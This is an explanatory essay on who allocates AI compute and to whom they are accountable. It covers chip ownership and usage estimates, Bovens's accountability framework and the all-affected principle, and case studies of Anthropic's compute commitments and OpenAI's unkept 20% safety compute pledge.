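# Who should govern the allocation of AI compute, and who is accountable for it

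## What AI compute is and who decides where it goes

Compute is the computing power that companies, governments and researchers use to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. It is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms (the procedures by which a system learns from data). Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it almost for free, but while one company is using a chip, nobody else can. Someone therefore has to decide who gets the chips and what for, and a few companies and governments make most of those decisions. Whether they should, and to whom they are accountable, have become questions of public policy.

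### Chips, operations and units

An AI chip performs many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual standard for comparison. It cost about $34,000 at release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a series called Trainium.

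A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Together, 100,000 of them can do 10²⁰ per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 12 days at top speed. At 40% of top speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, it would take about a month.

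President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). The method, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out, is to divide each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips:

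H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit ignores memory and the speed of the connections between chips. It works better for training than for running finished models, and that difference is growing. In a study that Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists for November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

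### What the chips do

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for customers or inside the company. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies, and Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute goes to inference. Their evidence was older and covered machine learning in general. Amazon's cloud business said inference made up 90% of its machine learning workload, and at Google, inference used 60% of machine learning energy from 2019 to 2021.

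Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, divide their compute differently. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, in which staff try out ideas, rather than to the final training runs of released models. A rule that counts only each model's final run would miss most of that compute.

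### Five levels of decision

Decisions at five levels determine who gets to use AI chips and for what. Governments decide which countries may buy chips. Electricity utilities, grid operators and planning authorities decide which sites get power and permission to build. Chip sellers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, decide which companies get chips. Managers at the company that controls the chips decide what to use them for. Whoever sells the finished service decides which customers to serve, how much each may use and what to charge.

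Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024. Its owner was Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. At the H100's release price, that many chips would cost $3.4 billion, not including servers, cables or a building.

At the level of countries, the block needed no export licence because buyer and site were both American. A Chinese company could not lawfully have bought it, since the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that issues export licences, eased this restriction. Its new rule allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China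 Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank study, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips into China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, so deciding where chips may go does not fully determine who may use them.

The site needed electricity. An H100 server holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips draw about 128 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A company needs a utility's agreement to draw that much from a grid, and it needs permits for the building. Chips delivered before the site has power have to be stored until it does.

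Nvidia first decided which company got the chips. Demand has exceeded supply for years, and Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that even buyers with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. In 2026 xAI made a second allocation decision. It rented all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second site to Anthropic, a rival developer, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The chips stayed in Memphis and their owner did not change, but a private contract gave Anthropic control over their use.

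Anthropic's managers now decide how to divide the original 100,000 chips among training the next model, experiments and running existing models for customers (inference). If they copied OpenAI's even split of 2025, 50,000 chips would go to inference. They would then have to decide which customers get to use those chips. Developers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, so the bill roughly follows the compute a customer uses. Companies therefore choose among customers mainly by price, though they can also cap usage, favour large accounts or refuse service.

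### Who owns the world's AI compute

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to an estimate Epoch AI published in April 2026. The five are "hyperscalers", companies that own very large data centres and in most cases rent out part of them. Google alone held about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

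These numbers are estimates rather than counts from a public register. Epoch's researchers first estimate how many chips each designer has sold, using company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. They then use Nvidia's disclosures and buyers' capital spending to divide the chips among owners, and simulate the uncertain quantities to get a median and a range. They count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. The day after the 71% figure appeared, they corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). If the 71% was calculated from the old total, the true share is nearer 75%.

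Who owns AI compute is a poor indicator of who uses it. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Compute in use, H100e (median) | 90% interval | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company, Google |
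| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. Companies had bought about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. So the five developers were using about two-fifths to half of the working total. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models or the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users. Google DeepMind used only about a third of what its parent company owned.

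AI compute is distributed even more unevenly by country. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to customs-based estimates from October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figures for owners and users are all a year old, and the industry's stock of compute tripled during 2025. If the stock has grown at a similar rate since, those figures leave out most of the chips now in service.

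### Why compute looked governable

In 2018 Hwang raised the idea of governing AI through its hardware, but Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for it in February 2024. They argued that compute combines four properties that data, algorithms and skilled people do not: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. These properties give an authority three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through a register of chips or compulsory reports from cloud companies. Allocation is steering compute towards some countries, developers or purposes, as governments do when they fund public compute for academics. Enforcement is making people comply with rules, by cutting off a customer who breaks them or, more speculatively, by building chips that stop working without a valid licence. Sastry and colleagues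 disagreed among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

Some of the four properties still hold better than others. Supply is about as concentrated as it was. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines it uses to print the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

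Whoever holds the chips can easily deny others access, as a cloud company does when it disconnects a customer, but a government that has to police resale across borders has a harder time. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country and more than six times the original Memphis block.

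Large data centres can be detected because they cover the area of several football fields and need planning permits and a heavy power supply. By September 2026, outside researchers had used satellite images and permit data to locate 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government with the legal power to demand utility records would probably find more. However, as Sastry and colleagues conceded, seeing a building does not reveal what its chips are computing. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer training methods need less communication between chips, so a developer can spread one run over several sites or over machines that volunteers contribute. Such a run is harder to detect and shut down, and a developer could split it up deliberately to stay under a reporting threshold.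 They still think export controls are useful.

Chips are still straightforward to count, but the count is now a weaker guide to what a model can do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model can often give better answers if it spends more compute on each one, so a model trained with less compute than a legal threshold might match one trained with more. When the paper appeared, many of the techniques for using extra compute this way stopped helping beyond a certain point, which limited the effect, but the argument still counts against any rule based on training compute alone.

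Gains in algorithmic efficiency undermine the 2024 case the most. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. After two years, a model that today needs all 100,000 chips for a month would need about 11,000 at the lower rate and 28 at the higher rate, which is too few for a satellite or utility to detect. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that control through compute would probably fail once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

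Sastry and colleagues anticipated this and offered a partial answer. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given capability, but the companies with the most compute use those algorithms too, so the most capable models should still come from a few very large clusters as long as extra compute keeps improving results. This answer is sound for people concerned with who controls the leading systems, but it offers much less to those who fear one particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because that capability takes less compute every year whatever happens at the frontier. For that case, Sastry and colleagues suggested using the large, governable clusters to build defences before the capability spreads.

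Their paper leaves open who should hold these powers. It uses "policymaker" for any "(ideally legitimate)" authority able to change rules or behaviour, including decision-makers at AI companies as well as lawmakers and coalitions of governments. It also warns that central control over compute could help officials suppress dissent, or help powerful companies use regulation for their own benefit. A cloud company can cut off a competitor using the same properties of compute that would let a regulator cut off a reckless developer.

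## What it means to be accountable

A regulator and a cloud company that cut off the same AI developer have the same effect on it, but they may have to answer to different people afterwards. People often mean this kind of difference when they call a decision-maker accountable or unaccountable, but they also use the word loosely for openness, efficiency, fairness or good government in general. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined it narrowly enough to test. He wanted to know whether the European Union (EU) had the accountability deficits that its critics alleged, so he needed a way to tell when accountability was missing.

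He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

### The parts of the definition

Suppose a public agency awards time on a national supercomputer and a parliamentary committee oversees the agency. The agency is the actor, and the committee is the forum. An actor can be an organisation or a single official. A forum can also be a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist, but it has to be a specific person or body, so a press release addressed to the general public does not count as accountability.

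The agency's duty to explain may come from a statute. Bovens also accepts informal duties, such as the expectation that officials will take questions from the press, and duties that actors take on voluntarily, such as an audit. The agency may have to give reasons as well as figures. If it gave 40% of the machine's time to one company, it has to say why. The committee must then be able to challenge the account if the figures look wrong or the award looks improper, and to reach its own verdict.

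Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, since otherwise an actor could give its account and carry on as before. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. The word also leaves out the rewards that a good verdict can bring. Consequences range from fines and prison to a minister's resignation or the damage that a televised hearing does to a career. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

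The drawback of this broad reading is that if a journalist can be a forum and bad publicity a consequence, nearly every well-known company is accountable to somebody. Bovens deals with this by treating the existence of an accountability relationship as a yes-or-no question and its adequacy as a matter of degree. To judge whether a company's accountability to newspapers is adequate, one must therefore know how much the newspapers can find out and how much the company cares about bad publicity.

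It can also be hard to identify the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. With compute, those people often work for different organisations. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, SpaceXAI owns the chips, Anthropic decides what they run and a utility supplies electricity, so each can refer a complaint to the others. Within a single organisation, a forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual according to their part. Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest, but it requires the forum to find out who did what. Courts and regulators often pursue the organisation instead to avoid that work.

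### Similar ideas that are not the same

People most often confuse accountability with transparency. A developer might publish every quarter how it divides its compute between research and customers. Anyone could read the figures, but nobody would have the right to question the developer about them or the means to act on a poor answer. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, because a forum needs information to work with.

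Responsibility, in the everyday sense, means having a task or taking it seriously. The sole owner of a data centre may set aside a tenth of its capacity for medical research out of a sense of duty, and take it back a year later without telling anyone.

Legal liability is a duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. For example, a cloud company's contract may promise customers a credit for every hour that their chips are out of service. The company pays this credit automatically, without having to explain the failure. It is accountable as well as liable when a court makes it justify itself before it pays.

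A decision-maker is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to decide. An elected parliament might by law let a panel of scientists award time on a national supercomputer, without requiring reports, allowing appeals or giving anyone the power to dismiss the panel. The panel would be legitimate but not accountable for its awards. Bovens still expects accountability to strengthen legitimacy, since people accept authority more readily when officials have to justify themselves.

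Control is harder to separate from accountability, because accountability is one form of control. Orders, laws and payments also direct people's conduct, but can do so without any exchange of reasons. A chip seller could make a cloud company drop a customer by threatening to delay the company's next delivery, without having to listen to the company's side.

Timing helps to distinguish accountability from control. Accountability looks back at what an actor has done, although the prospect of it can change behaviour in advance. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) applies this distinction strictly. It classes impeachment as accountability, but counts the US president's veto among checks and balances because it stops a bill before it becomes law. Bovens is more lenient and counts a forum's veto as a possible consequence of being held to account. The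 disagreement matters for compute because refusing an export licence or building permit works as a veto. On the strict view, an agency that refuses a licence is controlling the exporter, whereas one that revokes a licence because the exporter could not justify an earlier shipment is holding the exporter to account.

### Answering to those who gave the power or to those it affects

Bovens's definition leaves open which forum an actor should answer to. Grant and Keohane find two answers in political thought. In the delegation model, the people who entrusted someone with power are entitled to judge how that person uses it. In the participation model, the people affected by the decisions have that right. Citizens of a democracy seldom notice the difference, because voters both choose the government and live under its laws.

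The two models lead to different judgments of the World Bank. Governments created the Bank, fund it and control its executive board. Joseph Stiglitz, its chief economist, had to resign after he antagonised the US government, which is how accountability should work on the delegation model. Poor people in borrowing countries had no comparable power over the Bank's staff. Campaign groups that claimed to speak for them called the Bank unaccountable, and on the other model they were right. Bank officials said the same of the campaign groups, which nobody had appointed, and on the delegation model the officials were right too.

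Companies are much more accountable by the standards of the delegation model than by those of the participation model. Shareholders delegate power to managers and can act against them, within the limits of the law on directors' duties. But shareholders have a common interest in profit and little reason to object when the company gains at outsiders' expense. Grant and Keohane therefore deny that accountability to shareholders can substitute for accountability to outsiders. Outsiders can pressure a company through its sales and reputation, as campaigners against sweatshops did with Nike, but this works best when the company has a consumer brand to protect. A firm that rents chips to other firms is less vulnerable to a boycott than one that sells a chatbot to the public.

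The participation model has its own difficulty, which is defining who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

### Who belongs to the public of a compute decision

Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem, and they have two main answers to it. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Under the all-subjected principle, only those the decision binds or coerces should have a say.

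In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a very broad version of the all-affected principle. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part, so the affected people cannot be identified first and then allowed to decide. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Fung and Gray (2024) report in *The All-Affected Principle* that he concluded everybody in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them.

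Suppose Anthropic's managers take 50,000 of the chips in Memphis away from customers and use them to train the next model. The service may become slower or more expensive for customers, and rival developers will face a stronger competitor. A very capable model may put people in some occupations out of work, and a dangerous one may harm people anywhere. The data centre's neighbours have a stake in its noise and power supply, but little stake in this decision, because the chips use about the same amount of electricity either way.

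On Goodin's version, the public for this decision is everyone in the world. Other versions are narrower. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that any complete version must specify whether people have to be actually, probably or only possibly affected, and whether all their interests count or just the important ones. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Applied to a company, the same standard includes Anthropic's customers in the public, along with the workers if Anthropic could foresee that the model would replace them.

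The all-subjected principle gives a much smaller public. Most theorists who use it have state law in mind, and a company makes no state law when it changes what its chips compute, so on that reading the decision has no public. *Three Conceptions of Law in Democratic Theory* (Beckman, 2022) argues for a wider reading, which counts as law the rules of any institution that makes and applies them through established procedures. This covers companies, which make rules for their employees. The public would then include the engineers who have to work within the new allocation, and arguably the customers whose contracts let Anthropic cap their use, but it would still exclude the displaced worker and the injured stranger.

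The all-affected and all-subjected principles differ less over who should have a say when a government makes the decision. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), notes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for acts such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so even the all-subjected principle would give some foreigners a vote. An American rule on chip exports likewise binds foreign companies that resell the chips. A university in China that can no longer get the chips is affected, whether or not the rule binds it.

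For compute, the all-affected principle is the more useful guide, because private decisions about it bind few people and affect many. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) gives the principle some theoretical support. It finds serious difficulties in even the best account of subjection, and suggests treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one. The all-affected principle also has well-known problems. A rejected suitor, for example, is deeply affected by a marriage but has no claim to vote on it. But both principles are mainly about who should take part in a decision, and asking whether affected people have a forum afterwards is a weaker demand. Fung and Gray describe a similarly modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire. If a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the investigation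 may find that the real problem lies elsewhere.

### Five questions

The first four questions below come from Bovens's definition, and the fifth comes from the participation model. Anyone can ask them of a company, a ministry or an international body that allocates compute.

1. **Who must explain?** There has to be an identifiable organisation or official with a duty to account for the decision.
2. **To whom?** There has to be a particular forum that can ask questions and judge the answers.
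3. **With what information?** The forum needs enough detail about the decision, and about the reasons for it, to notice a bad one.
4. **Under what sanction?** Someone must be able to make the actor worse off, for example by dismissing managers, cutting a budget, imposing a fine or taking business elsewhere.
5. **Does the forum represent those affected?** It may do so because they elect it, because they can bring complaints to it, or because the law requires it to protect them.

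An accountability gap exists when a decision seriously affects people and no forum acting for them can question or sanction whoever made it. A decision-maker can fully satisfy the first four questions and still leave such a gap. Accountability can also be excessive. Bovens warns that very strict democratic control can turn public agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies, and that an organisation with many forums may face different criteria from each.

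### A central bank and a family company

The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, and the bank's president answers for its decisions in public. The EU treaties require the bank to report every year to the European Parliament and other EU institutions, and the president normally appears before a parliamentary committee four times a year. The bank also publishes its forecasts and an account of each meeting on interest rates. It therefore does well on the first three questions.

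The sanctions are deliberately weak. The treaties forbid the bank to take instructions from governments or EU institutions. Parliament can criticise the president but cannot dismiss her. Members of the executive board serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove one early, at the request of the bank's governing bodies. The Court can also annul measures that exceed the bank's powers. Grant and Keohane would call this the trustee form of delegation, in which officials use their own judgement and can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within their powers and served the purpose of their office. The bank's main purpose is to keep prices stable, and the usual argument for independence is that politicians facing an election would be tempted to keep interest rates too low.

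The answer to the fifth question depends on where a person lives. A borrower in Spain can vote for the European Parliament, which questions the president of the European Central Bank. But Montenegro uses the euro without belonging to the EU, so a borrower there is affected by the same interest rates and cannot vote for any forum to which the bank must answer.

An imaginary American company makes parts for car manufacturers, and five members of one family own all its shares. The chief executive decides to close a factory that employs a third of the workers in a small town, and must explain this to the owners. They can demand any document and can dismiss the chief executive the same afternoon, which is a far stronger sanction than any the European Parliament can threaten. Because the company has so few owners and does not sell its shares to the public, it need not publish the annual reports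 that listed companies file.

The town gets much less. A 1988 federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give the workers and the local government 60 days' notice of a factory closure. The company has to announce the closure but does not have to justify it, and the penalty for late notice is mainly back pay. The townspeople cannot do much as consumers either, because they do not buy parts for car factories. They face an accountability gap even though the chief executive answers to a forum with full information and complete power to dismiss. If the company had to publish its accounts, the town would know more about why the factory closed, but it would still have no way to make the owners answer for it.

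## How private firms allocate compute

When private companies allocate AI chips, the people who can demand an explanation are mostly the companies' owners and the business partners they have contracts with. The decisions start at the chip factory and end with a manager deciding how many chips each research team gets.

### From the factory to the buyer

TSMC makes the first allocation when it divides its production capacity among chip designers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, reserve that capacity long before they need it. Each also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and time on the packaging lines that join memory to processor. A designer that runs short of any one of these cannot finish its chips.

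The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and Broadcom recently doubled its TPU shipments in a single quarter. The biggest buyers' spending has grown faster still, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though part of any rise may reflect higher prices. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how much compute these buyers can get. If so, the companies that control chips and powered data centers have more say than banks over who gets compute.

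Nvidia has published no rule for choosing among its customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. No outside body checks whether it does so. Buyers also appeal to Huang in person. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told analysts later that year that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for chips over dinner.

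A buyer can also redirect chips after ordering them. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to X, his social media company. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on, which may well have been true. But Tesla is a listed company, and its shareholders, who had a stake in those chips, learned of the decision from CNBC's report.

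Suppliers also invest in the companies that buy from them. In 2025 Nvidia, which already owned shares in the cloud company CoreWeave, agreed to pay until 2032 for any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Such deals let a young company order equipment it could not yet afford, and the supplier shares the loss if demand falls short. They also give the supplier a financial reason to favour those buyers when chips are scarce.

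### Anthropic's commitments

A developer has to order compute years before it knows how much it will sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and cannot pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic planned around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. It then had to buy more compute at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026 its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of that was for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts.

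Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, describes many of the longer contracts but leaves the total blank, and reporters have given very different figures. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that arrives between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

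The lower totals leave out most of the cloud contracts. Under a lease, Anthropic rents particular equipment or buildings, whereas under a cloud contract it commits to spending a certain sum on a supplier's computing services. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the four largest cloud contracts as of October.

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave early |
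|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it never delivered |

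The four add up to $389.9 billion. Adding the $417 billion in leases makes $807 billion, which explains the figure of roughly $800 billion. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda bring the cloud purchases to at least $475 billion and the total to at least $892 billion.

Anthropic gave its own total a week later, in an amendment of 2 November. It put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The two totals are close, which suggests that leases and cloud purchases are separate items and that adding them involves little double counting. The comparison does not prove this, because the amendment also covers later deals and raises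 Google's minimum to $121.3 billion. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) gives a smaller figure for leases, but it counts only leases signed by 30 June that had not yet started.

A second amendment, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread over the years to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic would need 13 years to take in that much revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The October prospectus excluded the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for 2028 to 2031 from its table of commitments. If the November total also excludes it, Anthropic's plans come to more than $1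 trillion.

Anthropic is firmly committed to only part of this spending. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums that now total $276.2 billion, even if it leaves the chips idle. Spending under its agreements with SpaceXAI should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, but either company can cancel after the first months of 2027. Anthropic could therefore avoid paying most of the $120.5 billion, and SpaceXAI, a rival that trains its own models, could take back the chips on three months' notice.

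### What suppliers can demand

Several suppliers also finance Anthropic, and they attach conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion of the same shares and will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity. Broadcom has offered $42 billion in loans to cover chip rent and will absorb losses on a separate $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults.

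These companies have detailed information about Anthropic and can withhold money from it, so they are much better placed than the public to hold it to account. But they are interested in payment and growth. A supplier that ties its funding to revenue targets can withhold money when Anthropic's revenue falls, whether Anthropic lost customers through bad service or turned them away for safety reasons. The reported terms include no comparable penalty for neglecting safety research. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, and the prospectus warns that they could put their own compute needs first.

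### How a developer divides its compute

AI developers divide their chips among four main uses. Capabilities research improves what models can do, through experiments, data generation and training runs. Safety research covers ways to keep models under control and prevent misuse. The other two uses are running finished models for customers and running them for the company's own staff. These categories overlap, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and running a model to write code for researchers is both internal use and capabilities research.

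Outsiders long had little more than estimates of OpenAI's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $2 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and development. By this estimate, only about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development budget, went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

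Anthropic's prospectus is newer evidence, and it is firmer because the law penalises false statements in a prospectus. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill.

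The only figure for safety's share of compute covers a single week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers publicly disclose how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems did largely on their own took about 12%.

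If Anthropic divided the original 100,000 chips in Memphis in these proportions, about 27,000 would serve customers. Up to 73,000 would go to research and development, including about 4,400 for safety. These estimates are rough because they combine half a year of spending with one week of use. Anthropic also chose the week and decided which research counted as safety. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make it harder for Anthropic to skew them in its favor.

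Senior managers decide how a firm divides its compute. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that chief executive Sam Altman and the head of the products division decided how much compute went to research and how much to products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among teams. A refusal at that stage can end a researcher's project, because experiments can't run without chips.

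### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Because the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured up to then, the company could have kept it while safety research shrank to a small share of its work. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, so that it had pledged 20,000. If its compute then tripled every year, as its spending has, it would have 900,000 chips two years later, and the same 20,000 would be about 2% of them.

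By most accounts OpenAI did not keep even that pledge. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled for compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In July five US senators wrote to the company to ask whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety efforts across the whole company, not one team. Under that reading, the 20% could include filters and monitoring that OpenAI would need anyway to sell its products.

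Probably no one outside OpenAI could have enforced the pledge. OpenAI made it to the public rather than in a contract, so no other party had a contractual right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims, but it would have had to show that the pledge mattered to customers. That would have been difficult because few people are likely to have subscribed to ChatGPT because of a research budget. The senators could ask questions but could not penalize OpenAI for a poor answer.

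OpenAI's board could have ordered managers to give the team the chips, though there is no public sign that it did. The team's leaders knew how much compute they were getting, but their only way to penalize the company was to leave. When they did, OpenAI lost two of its best-known scientists, but the team still did not get the chips.

The pledge does badly on the five questions from the start. OpenAI named nobody who had to account for it and no forum to receive the account. It published no figures, so the public depended on leaks. The sanctions were bad publicity and resignations. Nobody with the power to insist that OpenAI keep the pledge acted for the people the research was supposed to protect, who on OpenAI's own view of the danger were nearly everyone.

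### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

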